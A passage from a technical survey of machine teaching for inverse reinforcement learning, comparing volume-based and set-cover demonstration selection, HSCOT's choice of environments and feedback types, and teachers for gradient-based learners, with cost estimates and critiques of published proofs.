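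If the volume method needed 17 pairs for a complete lesson and kept gaining 1.8 pairs per tenfold increase in samples, it would need about 560 billion samples, and Brown and Niekum's program would run for about 18 years on each grid. The gain per tenfold increase was growing, so the real number of samples may be smaller. But even a thousandfold increase, to ten billion samples, would take about four months per grid.

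Harmful ties may also have shortened some lessons by reducing the volume to zero. This could happen in Brown and Niekum's grids because they assume that a teacher with several optimal actions may take any of them. But if ties had ended most of the lessons, extra samples would have made little difference to their length, and the lessons more than doubled in length. The averages don't separate the two causes, since they could include a few very short lessons among longer ones.

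### More features

In a second test, Brown and Niekum varied the number of features while keeping the grid size at 6×6, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. The volume method used a million samples.

They changed two other things to give the volume method a better chance. The teacher followed a deterministic policy, so it never showed two tied actions in the same state. Each demonstration was a trajectory of up to six state-action pairs instead of a single pair.

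As the number of features increased, the set-cover method chose more demonstrations, while the number of state-action pairs chosen by the volume method levelled off and even fell slightly. With ten or more features, the volume method consistently chose too few pairs. It also took nearly a thousand times as much computing as the set-cover method.

A lesson should usually become longer as features are added, because the teacher has more weights to constrain. If the remaining region of weights contains no complete line, it has at least as many non-redundant constraints as there are features. With four actions, each state-action pair adds at most three constraints, so a teacher who shows single pairs needs at least five of them for 15 features. A trajectory can cover more constraints than a single pair, but the total to cover still grows with the number of features.

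The volume method's limit does not grow with the number of features in the same way. If each round leaves one-eighth of the samples, a million samples fall to one after about 6.6 rounds, whether there are five features or fifty. A trajectory can remove more samples than a single pair can, so the samples may run out after even fewer demonstrations. This would explain why the curve levels off.

The 9×9 test varied the number of samples with the features fixed, while the 6×6 test varied the number of features with the samples fixed. Together, they suggest a teacher using the volume method needs more samples whenever it adds features. Cakmak and Lopes' original tasks would not have revealed this because they had only three features.

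### Counting the operations

Run times depend on the programmer and the computer as well as the method, so it helps to count arithmetic operations. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, k the number of features, N the number of samples, m the number of candidate demonstrations, and H the number of state-action pairs in each demonstration. For simplicity, we assume that each action has one certain outcome and each state has one best action.

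Both methods start by finding the optimal policy and its feature counts. Value iteration, the usual algorithm for finding the policy, repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. Each sweep takes about S × A updates for S states and A actions. At a discount factor of 0.95, about 270 sweeps reduce the error to a millionth of its initial size, which means roughly 87,000 updates on a 9×9 grid with four actions.

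The feature counts come from a system of S linear equations. Solving it directly takes about S³/3 multiplications, plus S² for each feature, or about 230,000 in total for the 9×9 grid. Brown and Niekum's program needs to solve it only once for each true reward. Each state then gives A − 1 constraints, for a total of 3 × 81 = 243 if no state has tied optimal actions. A state with ties contributes the constraints of every optimal action, up to 12 in all, although many may be duplicates.

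From here on, the methods differ.

| Step | Method | How the work grows | On the 9×9 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the feature counts | Both | S³/3 + k·S² multiplications | 230,000 |
| Form the constraints | Both | S·(A − 1)·k subtractions | 1,944 |
| Remove redundant constraints | Set cover | S·(A − 1) linear programs with k unknowns | At most 243 programs |
| Choose the next demonstration | Set cover | m·H·(A − 1) lookups per round | 243 |
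| Choose the next demonstration | Volume | m·H·(A − 1)·k·N multiplications per round | 19.4 billion with 10⁷ samples |

The last row follows from how the volume method scores a candidate. For each sample, it multiplies eight weights by eight differences in feature counts, and repeats this for three constraints per pair. Scoring 81 candidates on ten million samples therefore takes 8 × 3 × 81 × 10⁷, or about 2 × 10¹⁰, multiplications. This assumes that the program stores which samples the earlier demonstrations ruled out. If it rechecks the old constraints for every candidate, the number of multiplications grows with each round.

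The amount of computing a linear program needs is harder to state exactly. The standard simplex method moves from corner to corner of the permitted region. The number of multiplications per move is roughly the number of constraints times the number of unknowns, which here is at most 243 × 8 = 1,944. If each program takes 50 moves, all 243 programs need about 24 million multiplications. That is about a thousandth of the number needed for one round of the volume method with ten million samples.

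Brown and Niekum's linear programs probably took even less time each. The whole set-cover method took 0.965 seconds, so each linear program took at most four milliseconds. Brown and Niekum name finding the policy and the feature counts as the main bottlenecks when a learner has to run the method repeatedly.

### How much of the gap comes from the program

With ten million samples, the volume method took more than 10,000 times as long as the set-cover method, though not all of the difference is inherent in the volume method.

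The volume method ran an average of 8.45 rounds that each added a pair, plus a last round that found nothing to add. Each round covered 81 start states, and the method spent about 13 seconds on each state with ten million samples and 0.6 seconds with ten thousand. A thousand times as many samples took only 21 times as long, so with ten thousand samples the program must have spent most of its time on something other than testing them. Part of the reason may be that, in the published pseudocode, the teacher regenerates the trajectories from every start state in every round.

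With ten thousand samples, one round of the volume method takes about 19 million multiplications, close to the rough estimate for all the linear programs in the set-cover method. Yet the volume method took 248 seconds, while the set-cover method took less than one.

A faster program could test every sample against all 243 constraints once, using 2 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, and store the results. Each result is a yes or a no, so ten million samples would need about 300 megabytes. To score a candidate in a later round, the program would just look up the results for the candidate's three constraints and count the surviving samples. At a billion multiplications per second, the main calculation would take about 20 seconds instead of nearly three hours.

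Better programming could close much of the gap in speed, but it would not improve the policy loss, because the teacher would still choose the same incomplete set of demonstrations from the same samples.

More features would widen the gap again. Going from eight features to 16 doubles the work for each move in a linear program. If the number of moves also doubles, the set-cover method takes about four times as long. For the volume method, testing each sample takes twice as long. If the demonstrations reveal only the sign of each weight, the remaining region shrinks from 1/256 of the box to 1/65,536, so the teacher also needs 256 times as many samples to keep the same number inside it. The total work is then 512 times as large, and would be larger still if the demonstrations also revealed how the weights compare with one another.

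Speed is especially important when another algorithm runs the teaching algorithm many times. Brown and Niekum designed a learner that works out how a good teacher would have taught each of many possible rewards. In one task, it took 1,000 steps through the possible rewards. If every step needed a new teaching set, and each set took as long to compute as on the 9×9 grids, the 1,000 steps would take about 16 minutes with the set-cover method and about four months with the volume method using ten million samples.

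### More states

Brown and Niekum used grids of several sizes, but they changed the number of features or the length of the demonstrations at the same time. No experiment by them, by Cakmak and Lopes or by Larian and colleagues varies only the number of states. We therefore rely on counting operations to understand larger environments.

Doubling the width and height of a square grid gives it four times as many states, and therefore four times as many constraints and linear programs. Each program also has up to four times as many constraints, so removing the redundant constraints takes about 16 times as long, or longer if each program also takes more steps to solve. One round of the volume method takes only four times as long if the number of samples stays the same.

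The volume method would therefore do less arithmetic on a large enough grid. With 50 moves per linear program and ten million samples, the two methods would need about the same number of multiplications at 200,000 constraints, which corresponds to a grid of about 258 by 258 cells. This estimate assumes that the volume method tests each sample against each constraint only once. Even where it does less arithmetic, the volume method would probably still stop too early.

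Solving for the feature counts directly would become a bottleneck well before that, because the work grows with the cube of the number of states. On a grid, the program can instead update the counts in repeated sweeps, as it does for the policy, because each state's counts depend only on those of the next cell. Each sweep takes time proportional to the number of states.

If there are only two features and the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) has an interior, at most two constraints are non-redundant, so two state-action pairs are enough demonstration, however many states the environment has. Bharti and colleagues point out that with three or more features, the number of non-redundant constraints has no upper limit.

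In their diamond game, two demonstrations still teach the whole rule when there are ten slots instead of six, which gives 9,765,624 boards. The six-slot game has 78,120 constraints, but the learner sees only the slot number and the number of edges, so at most 105 different feature differences can occur. Removing duplicates before running the linear programs therefore avoids almost all of the computation.

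Removing duplicate constraints helps less in grids with discounted rewards. Two cells may require the same detour, but their feature counts can differ slightly if they are at different distances from the next feature that matters. The resulting constraints then point in slightly different directions, so the program cannot treat them as duplicates.

### Later uses of the two methods

Several later papers use the set-cover method as a baseline, but the ones discussed here do not test it against the volume method again, so Brown and Niekum's results are still the main evidence for how the two compare.

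*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the set-cover method as an improvement on the volume method, particularly when there are many features, but its own tasks have only three. In one task, a robot delivers a package and has to decide whether to go around patches of mud. The patches can be in different places, which gives the teacher 25,600 demonstrations to choose from.

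The paper uses set cover to find the most informative demonstrations, then sorts all 25,600 demonstrations by the size of the region of weights that each leaves possible. The robot's cost per action serves as the unit, so only two weights are unknown and the region is a polygon, whose area a computer can calculate exactly and almost instantly. In a task this small, the volume method would not need random samples, which would remove the main objection to it.

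*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) also uses the set-cover method as one of its baselines. The teacher computes the whole lesson before training starts. Once the learner has received all of it, the teacher picks any further demonstrations at random, because set cover doesn't rank them.

Larian and colleagues remove duplicate constraints in their version of set cover, but the algorithm they describe still covers every distinct constraint, including redundant ones. Judging by the 9×9 grids, using linear programs to remove the redundant constraints too might shorten their lessons considerably, at least where demonstrations are the only kind of feedback.

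### Continuous states

When states vary continuously, as a robot's position does, the teacher has to build its list of constraints from sampled trajectories. Brown and Niekum propose starting the trajectories from a representative set of states.

The teacher also needs the feature counts of each action, and it cannot solve one equation per state if there are infinitely many. Brown and Niekum suggest learning them from experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning call feature counts "successor features", and have developed ways to estimate them without a model of the environment. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, the program moves its estimate of μ(s, a) slightly towards

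φ(s) + γ·μ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy takes next. A neural network can make these estimates for states that the agent has never visited. The teacher also needs good estimates for actions that the policy rejects, so the agent has to try some of them or learn from other behaviour that includes them.

Sampling states creates a problem similar to the one the volume method has with sampling rewards. Suppose only trajectories that start in a small region reveal an important constraint, and a random start has a 0.1% chance of landing there. A thousand random starts would all miss the region about 37% of the time. The set-cover method would then report that the lesson is complete, because the missing constraint would not be on its list.

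A larger sample reduces this risk, but removing the redundant constraints then takes longer. With four actions, 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps give up to 60,000 constraints. If there are eight features and each linear program takes 50 moves, the programs would need about 1.4 trillion multiplications, or 24 minutes at a billion per second. With 10,000 trajectories, they would take 100 times as long, about 40 hours. The teacher could save time by processing the trajectories in batches and removing redundant constraints after each batch.

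Brown and Niekum expect the method to stop after choosing a small subset of the sampled trajectories. This is likely if only a few constraints matter, but not if the BEC has a curved boundary. In the earlier example with a star and 30 other terminal cells, the cells were 12° apart and each gave a non-redundant constraint. If a cell could be at any angle, the constraints would enclose a round cone, and every new angle would add a non-redundant constraint. A teacher that sampled 1,000 trajectories, each revealing one new angle, would have to show all 1,000, because no two would cover the same constraint.

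Covering every constraint exactly is no longer a practical stopping rule in this case, but a tolerance would solve the problem. If the teacher treated two constraints as the same when their angles differed by at most 6°, as few as 30 demonstrations could cover the whole circle. The learner would be left with a slightly larger region than the true BEC, so the teacher would have to decide how much policy loss to accept.

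Errors in the estimated feature counts are harder to deal with. The most informative constraints often come from states in which two actions are almost equally good, where a small error can reverse the sign of the difference in value and make the constraint exclude the true weights. The teacher knows the true weights and can discard any such constraint, but it cannot as easily detect an error that moves or tilts a constraint's boundary without excluding them.

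Brown and Niekum did not test their proposal on a continuous task, and Larian and colleagues still listed continuous domains as future work in 2026. *Value Alignment Verification* used a continuous driving task, but to test whether another agent's values match a person's. The tester asks the agent which of two trajectories it prefers. Each answer gives a constraint from the features of only those two trajectories, so the tester does not need to estimate what would happen after every rejected action.

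## Choosing environments and other kinds of feedback as well

The teachers so far worked in one environment and could only demonstrate. In 2026, Larian and colleagues, including Brown, extended the set-cover method to remove both restrictions. In their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), the teacher can choose among many environments that share the same reward weights, such as several floor plans for one service robot. Besides demonstrating, it can compare two trajectories, correct the learner's trajectory or stop the learner.

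### How a second layout narrows down the reward

On the six-cell grid, even a complete lesson doesn't determine exactly how bad grey cells are. The penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white, but it could be a thousand times as large. The exact penalty makes no difference in that grid, because the agent always avoids grey.

It does make a difference in a taller grid. Give the grid four rows instead of two and block the middle column between the top and bottom rows, so that the way around the grey cell is a long U. With true weights of (−1, −4), the long way from the top right cell now costs 6.13 and the route through grey costs 5.41, so the teacher goes through grey. From the cell just below, the long way costs 5.70 and the route through grey costs 5.87, so the teacher goes around. These two choices give

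w1 ≥ 4.795·w0 and w1 ≤ 3.786·w0.

The penalty for grey is therefore between 3.786 and 4.795 times the penalty for white. Only 0.7% of the box remains, compared with 4.9% after a complete lesson in the smaller grid.

A learner that has seen only the smaller grid might choose the weights (−1, −10). It would act perfectly there, but in the taller grid it would take the long way from the top right and lose 0.72. The reverse problem cannot occur, because all weights that fit the taller grid also fit the smaller one.

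Larian and colleagues give a similar pair of layouts with two rows and three columns. They also drew 200 random layouts of that size and found that the remaining region varied greatly. It was typically larger in layouts with more grey cells.

### Turning other feedback into constraints

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice between options. The person is more likely to choose an option if it has a higher reward. If the person never makes mistakes, each choice becomes a linear inequality. Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory ξ. When the person prefers ξ⁺ to ξ⁻,

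w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0.

The kinds of feedback differ in which pairs of trajectories they can compare. The examples below all start in the top right cell of the six-cell grid.

| Feedback | What the person prefers | Example | Constraints | Share of the box left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (one trajectory) | The best action to every alternative, in each state visited | Take the detour | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 4.9% |
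| Comparison | One trajectory to any other | Bumping into the wall twice and then taking the detour is better than going through grey | w1 ≤ 3.786·w0 | 50% |
| Correction | An improved trajectory to the learner's own, from the same start | The learner goes through grey and the person changes this to the detour | w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 50% |
| Emergency stop | Standing still to carrying on | The person stops the learner just before it enters grey | w1 ≤ w0 | 50% |

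A comparison, a correction or a stop gives only one constraint, so it always leaves exactly half of the box. A demonstration can remove much more because it gives a constraint for each of several rejected alternatives in every state it visits.

The effect of an emergency stop depends on how long the learner then stands still. Larian and colleagues define the halted trajectory as equal in length to the original one, and the table follows this definition. But in the formula in their proof, the learner stands still forever. On the six-cell grid, that would give a total penalty of 10, compared with 5.41 for going through grey and finishing, so a person who never makes mistakes would not stop the learner.

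Some learners can already combine such feedback. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, infer a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops.

### A few queries or unlimited queries

To compare the kinds of feedback, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random items of one kind in a small layout with two features and measured the volume of the region that remained. They repeated this 100 times for each number of items. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every number of items, although one passage in the paper describes comparisons as overtaking them. Comparisons came close only at 15 items or more, while corrections and stops levelled off with much larger regions.

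With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest region. Each of the other kinds is a comparison with a restriction: one of the trajectories must be optimal, or both must start in the same state, or one must be a halted version of the other. A person who can compare any two trajectories can therefore supply every constraint that the other kinds give. The proof assumes that at least one comparison also adds something new, which makes the region strictly smaller. The printed formulas for corrections and stops include feedback that a rational person would never give, such as replacing a good trajectory with a worse one, so the result makes sense only without those cases.

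The ranking for small budgets applies to randomly chosen items, and a teacher can choose better ones. On the six-cell grid, the comparison in the table shows that two bumps and the detour are better than going through grey. A second comparison can show that going through grey is better than three bumps and the detour, which gives w1 ≥ 4.317·w0. Together, the two leave 0.4% of the box, less than a tenth of what all possible demonstrations in that grid leave. Demonstrations cannot provide this information because a good teacher would never bump into a wall or enter grey from that cell.

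The two comparisons even teach the learner enough for the taller grid. They show that the penalty for grey is between 3.786 and 4.317 times the penalty for white, which is within the range the taller grid requires.

### Directions that no trajectory tests

Comparisons could replace the taller grid because the six-cell grid already contains both colours. If ice were a third feature that appeared only in other environments, no two trajectories on the six-cell grid would differ in how much ice they cross, so no amount of feedback on that grid would constrain the weight on ice.

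A learner can also encounter two features constantly and still be unable to separate them. If the grey cells are exactly the wet cells, any two trajectories differ by equal amounts of grey and wet. Only the sum of the two weights then affects which trajectory is better, so the learner cannot tell whether the person dislikes grey cells or wet ones. An environment with a dry grey cell would let the learner distinguish the two.

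Larian and colleagues prove the general version. If the second environment has a feature difference between trajectories that we can't build by scaling and adding feature differences from the first, some wrong reward weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from the second.

To construct such weights, choose a vector u that is perpendicular to every feature difference d in the first environment but not to all those in the second. Then

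(w + εu)·d = w·d,

so adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves every preference in the first environment unchanged. With the right sign and a large enough ε, it reverses a preference in the second. For the weights on white, grey and ice, u is (0, 0, 1). For white, grey and wet, it is (0, 1, −1).

The theorem is about the reward, not behaviour. The policy loss could still be zero if the reversed preference is between two bad trajectories that the learner would never choose.

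The paper's two small layouts also don't illustrate the theorem. Each has only two features and gives two constraints whose boundaries point in different directions, so its trajectories already test every direction. As with the six-cell grid and the taller grid, the layouts differ in how close demonstrations bring the boundaries to the true weights. Comparisons in the layout with the farther boundaries could bring them closer.

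A second environment can sometimes remove nearly all the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that two suitably different environments typically identify the reward up to a constant, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds results for linear rewards and for any number of experts. But Cao and colleagues assume that the experts choose partly at random, with probabilities that depend on the value of each action, and that the learner knows these probabilities exactly. The learner can then work out how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal teacher's choices show only which is better.

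### The two greedy stages

HSCOT tries to use as few environments as possible and, within those, as few feedback items as possible.

1. In every training environment, list the possible feedback items and the constraints that each one gives.
2. Combine all the constraints and remove duplicates. Larian and colleagues call the result the constraint universe.
3. Choose the environment that offers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until the chosen environments offer the whole universe.
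4. Start again with nothing covered. From the chosen environments only, pick the item that covers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until the items cover the whole universe.

Each of the last two steps is an ordinary greedy set cover, so the logarithmic bound applies to each separately. The bound is weaker for environments because one environment can provide hundreds of constraints. The algorithm also counts every feedback item equally, although comparing two trajectories usually takes a person less effort than demonstrating one.

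The universe still includes redundant constraints, which the paper discards only when drawing the regions for the 200 random layouts. With several environments, covering these constraints can make the teacher use an environment it doesn't need.

For example, demonstrations in the taller of the two grids can give six distinct constraints and those in the smaller grid four, with two in common, so the universe has eight. HSCOT picks both environments and shows three trajectories. But only two of the eight constraints are non-redundant, and both come from the taller grid. A teacher that removed the six redundant ones first would need only that grid and two trajectories.

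### The 2026 experiments

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains. GridWorld consists of six-by-six grids. In LavaMiniGrid, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava, and the four features are the distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava and a small penalty per step. Each domain had 50 environments with the same reward weights but different layouts. The teacher could use 40, and the learner was tested on the other 10. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds.

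The learner used Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method, which searches for weights that separate the preferred behaviour from the alternatives by the widest margin. The baseline was a uniform teacher that chose the same number of feedback items at random across the environments.

With every kind of feedback, HSCOT's learner had zero policy loss in the held-out GridWorld environments and close to zero in the held-out LavaMiniGrid environments. The uniform teacher's learner had a higher loss in every case. In LavaMiniGrid, it did better with stops than with comparisons. People stop an agent just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they cross.

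HSCOT's loss was close to zero with demonstrations alone, and also when they were combined with another kind of feedback. These results therefore don't show that a mixture is better.

HSCOT covered the whole constraint universe, while the uniform teacher covered only a small part of it. HSCOT stops only when it has covered everything, so the policy loss in new environments is a more meaningful result than its full coverage.

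The table gives the average number of environments that each teacher used.

| Feedback | GridWorld, HSCOT | GridWorld, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

HSCOT used fewer environments than the uniform teacher every time, but usually only about one fewer. The uniform teacher's lessons were therefore worse because they came from less useful environments or contained less useful items, not because they came from too few environments.

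These numbers are hard to explain if the universe excludes only duplicate constraints. With comparisons in GridWorld, the uniform teacher used 7.2 environments, which implies about eight picks if each came from a random one of the 40. HSCOT had the same budget, and a comparison gives only one constraint, so HSCOT covered at most about eight constraints. Forty different layouts should produce far more. Perhaps the program also removed constraints implied by others, or had very few candidate items, or the uniform teacher's picks were concentrated in a few environments.

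Emergency stops did less well in the appendix, which maps the loss in all 50 LavaMiniGrid environments. The mean loss was 0.188 with stops and zero with each of the other kinds of feedback. The teacher could use some of the environments with a high loss, so covering every constraint from stops did not ensure good behaviour even in those. The universe in this test probably contained only constraints from stops. If it had also included the constraints from demonstrations, full coverage would have ruled out nearly all of these mistakes.

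The experiments do not compare HSCOT with the volume method, or with Brown and Niekum's set-cover algorithm run on all the environments at once. The second comparison would be easy to set up, because a teacher can treat the 40 environments as one large environment with 40 separate parts and run the algorithm on that, including the linear programs that remove redundant constraints. This might give an equally good lesson with fewer items, though possibly from more environments. Without this comparison, we cannot tell how much of HSCOT's advantage comes from choosing environments and how much from choosing items within them.

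### Choosing environments without knowing the reward

Earlier research tested the choice of environments separately, but with a learner that chose them itself and did not know the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) used a greedy rule much like the volume method. The learner cannot predict what the expert will do in a new environment, so it considers the least informative behaviour still possible there and picks the environment where that behaviour would remove the most volume.

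They tested this on ten-by-ten mazes in which the learner could place the walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner estimated volumes with 1,000 hit-and-run samples from the remaining region.

After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27 with greedy choice and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. An error of 0.97 is almost the difference between a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 0. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5.

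Shrinking the volume can waste effort on parts of the reward that never affect behaviour. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose the environment in which the learner's best current policy would lose the most return, averaged over the rewards it still considers possible. In one of their mazes, the expert walks to the nearest of three goals, so a learner that sees only that maze never learns about the other two. By moving obstacles, their learner located all three goals after three mazes. It did not do so when the obstacles were placed at random, which also sometimes made the maze impossible to solve.

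They also compared chosen environments, random environments and a single environment on four continuous control tasks, with 50 expert trajectories each time. The table shows the return in new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
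| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Having several environments helped a lot with Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots, but choosing those environments deliberately did not. Deliberate choice scored 18 points higher in the maze and 16 points higher in Swimmer. But the maze had only five runs and Swimmer ten, and each gap is at most about one and a half times its standard error, so the advantage could be due to chance.

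## Learners that update step by step or know they are being taught

The volume method, the set-cover method and HSCOT all choose the whole lesson before teaching starts. They also assume that the learner keeps every constraint it has seen, so the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect which constraints it ends up with, and repeating a demonstration adds nothing. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) study a learner that stores only its current reward weights. Each demonstration changes those weights a little, so both order and repetition matter.

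### One step per demonstration

This learner uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats behaviour as partly random. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a). The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions, instead of the value of the best action. After seeing one trajectory ξ from start state s, the learner updates its weights once:

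w ← w + η·(μ(ξ) − μ(π, s)).

Here η is the learning rate, μ(ξ) denotes the feature counts of the demonstrated trajectory, and μ(π, s) denotes the counts the learner would expect if it followed its current policy from the same start. If the teacher crosses less mud than the learner would have, the weight on mud falls.

A small example shows why order matters. From each of two start states, A and B, the agent chooses between two terminal cells. The cells have two features, with weights x and y. At A, the cell the teacher chooses has one more unit of the first feature than the other cell and one fewer of the second. At B, it has one fewer of the first and two more of the second. The true weights are (3, 2), so the teacher's choice is better by 1 in both states. The learner's weights start at (0, 0), η = 1, and there is no discounting.

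| Demonstrations | Chance of the teacher's choice at A | Chance of the teacher's choice at B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A, then B | 19% | 93% |
| B, then A | 53% | 51% |
| A, then B, then A again | 54% | 54% |

A learner that enforces half-space constraints would satisfy both x ≥ y and 2y ≥ x after seeing the two demonstrations in either order. The gradient learner's weights after A and B are (−0.32, 1.14), which violate the first constraint. The demonstration at B undid what the learner learned at A, so the teacher has to show A again, whereas the set-cover method would have stopped after two demonstrations.

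### Steering the learner towards target weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues first assume an omniscient teacher, which knows the learner's current weights, its features and its update rule. The teacher can therefore predict the effect of each demonstration. It picks the one that brings the learner's weights closest to some target weights w*. If g = μ(ξ) − μ(π, s), this means minimizing

η²·‖g‖² − 2η·g·(w* − w).

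The first term penalizes large steps, and the second favours demonstrations that move the weights towards the target. The teacher cannot choose g freely, because it can show only trajectories that its own optimal policy would produce.

The target may differ from the true reward weights because this learner makes the teacher's choice more consistently as its weights are scaled up. In the example, a learner with the true weights, (3, 2), makes that choice 73% of the time, while one with weights (30, 20) does so more than 99.99% of the time. Scaling up the weights would not change the choices of a learner that always takes the best action.

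If the target is (3, 2), the learner starts 3.61 away from it. Showing A first reduces the distance to 3.54, while showing B first increases it to 3.64, so the omniscient teacher picks A. It then picks B, which leaves a distance of 3.43. Showing B and then A would have left 3.24, so the greedy choice isn't the best even for two demonstrations.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the omniscient teacher needs O(log 1/ε) trajectories to bring the policy loss below ε. The proof relies on each trajectory closing at least a fixed fraction β of the remaining distance, apart from a small error. After t trajectories, at most (1 − β)ᵗ of the original distance remains, plus the effect of the errors. With β = 0.1, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 22 trajectories. The theorem bounds the loss by the square root of the distance, so reducing the guaranteed loss tenfold takes about 44.

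The result has three conditions:

- The learner's reward model can represent behaviour whose loss is at most ε/2.
- The teacher knows target weights that produce such behaviour.
- At every step, the teacher has a demonstration that moves the learner almost straight towards the target.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The permitted error in the demonstration's direction shrinks with the fourth power of ε, so halving ε makes it 16 times smaller. In the example with A and B, the first step points at least 79° away from the target whichever demonstration the teacher picks, so the theorem doesn't apply.

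### Teaching without knowing the update rule

In practice, a teacher rarely knows how its learner updates. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore also propose a black-box teacher, which knows the true reward and tests the learner from time to time. It shows the trajectory whose true return differs most from the return the learner would get from the same start state. In the example, after one demonstration at A, the learner makes the wrong choice 27% of the time at A and 82% at B, so the teacher shows B.

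They tested both teachers in a simple driving task with 40 roads, five of each of eight types. Each road is two lanes wide and ten cells long, and may contain cars, stones, grass or pedestrians. The learner had already practised on four of the types. In ten runs, the omniscient teacher moved the learner's weights to the target fastest, and the black-box teacher was also much faster than one that picked demonstrations at random. On roads with a lane reserved for high-occupancy vehicles, the black-box teacher reduced the policy loss faster than the omniscient one, because the black-box teacher chooses roads by how much reward the learner loses on them.

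The black-box teacher's tests are a considerable burden for the learner. After every five demonstrations, the learner had to drive five times from each of the 40 starts, which is 200 drives, or 40 per demonstration.

The black-box teacher can also get stuck on roads whose rewards the learner cannot represent. In another test, the reserved lane was worth +1 per cell but −5 if police were present, which a learner with a linear reward could not represent. The loss on those roads stayed high, so the teacher kept choosing them, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the learner used a quadratic reward.

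Yengera and colleagues' *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* proposes a rule that requires neither the update rule nor the true reward, only the two policies. It defines the difficulty of a trajectory for an agent as 1 divided by the probability that the agent would take all its actions. The teacher then picks the trajectory with the largest ratio

difficulty for the learner / difficulty for the teacher.

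If the teacher's policy is deterministic, this is the trajectory the learner is least likely to produce. After a demonstration at A, the ratio is 1/0.73 = 1.4 for A and 1/0.18 = 5.5 for B, so this teacher also shows B.

The difficulty-ratio rule is closely related to the omniscient one. Without discounting, the logarithm of the ratio equals g·(w* − w) plus a constant for trajectories from the same start state. The rule therefore favours demonstrations that move the learner towards the target, and the teacher doesn't need to know any weights. It doesn't account for the size of the step, but this matters little if the learning rate is small. The proof treats the constant as the same for all trajectories, but it depends on the start state, so the two rules can give different rankings when trajectories have different start states.

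Yengera and colleagues also state an O(log 1/ε) guarantee, where ε is now the permitted distance from the target weights. However, the conditions in their proof can hold only if there is nothing to teach. Let L be the maximum length of a trajectory's feature counts and z the learner's largest distance from the target. The proof requires ηL ≤ 1 and ηL ≤ ε²β²/4, and it limits β to at most ηL/z. Combining these gives

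ε² ≥ 4z²/(ηL) ≥ 4z²,

so ε must be at least twice the largest distance. The proof counts the learner's own feature counts as an error, and these do not shrink as the learner improves. The case for the difficulty ratio therefore rests on its connection to the omniscient rule and on experiments.

### The set-cover method in the driving task

Yengera and colleagues included the set-cover method in their driving test, which also had eight types of road with five roads of each type. The learner took one gradient step at a time and had a quadratic reward, because the teacher's true reward combined the reserved lane and the police. The learner had already practised on either one or four of the types. In each round, the teacher picked a road and showed every trajectory its policy could produce there.

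Averaged over ten runs, the difficulty-ratio teacher consistently did better than the set-cover and random teachers. It also beat the omniscient teacher and did about as well as the black-box teacher. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, say the test showed that the set-cover method was no better than random. Yengera and colleagues show this comparison only in their learning curves, without stating the result or giving numbers for it.

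The result is plausible, mainly because the set-cover teacher became a random teacher as soon as its lesson ended. That teacher never needs to repeat a start, so the lesson had at most 40 rounds, and probably far fewer. One gradient step per road is rarely enough to learn what the road shows, and later steps can undo what was learned. The teacher also didn't take into account what the learner already knew, so it may have used rounds on roads that the learner had mastered.

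The true reward was not linear in the road's eight features either, so constraints on eight weights cannot fully describe it. Random choice also works fairly well in this task, because the chance that a particular type of road has not come up after 20 random roads is only about 7%. In Cakmak and Lopes' mazes, by contrast, only a few start states were informative.

The test therefore shows that covering each constraint once is not enough for this learner, but the set-cover method may still pick good demonstrations. Repeating the same demonstrations until the learner stopped improving would test the selection better.

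### Limited or outdated knowledge of the learner

Asking a person for 40 test drives per demonstration would be unrealistic, so Zayanov and colleagues let the teacher see only one learner trajectory per round. The teacher chooses where the learner starts and does inverse reinforcement learning itself to infer the learner's current reward from that trajectory. It then uses the difficulty ratio to choose a demonstration.

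They tested this on 40 roads with a linear reward. The learner in the test copied the teacher's actions using a linear score, taking one gradient step per trajectory, and did not infer a reward, despite the paper's title. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to reach three levels of policy loss, over 16 runs.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
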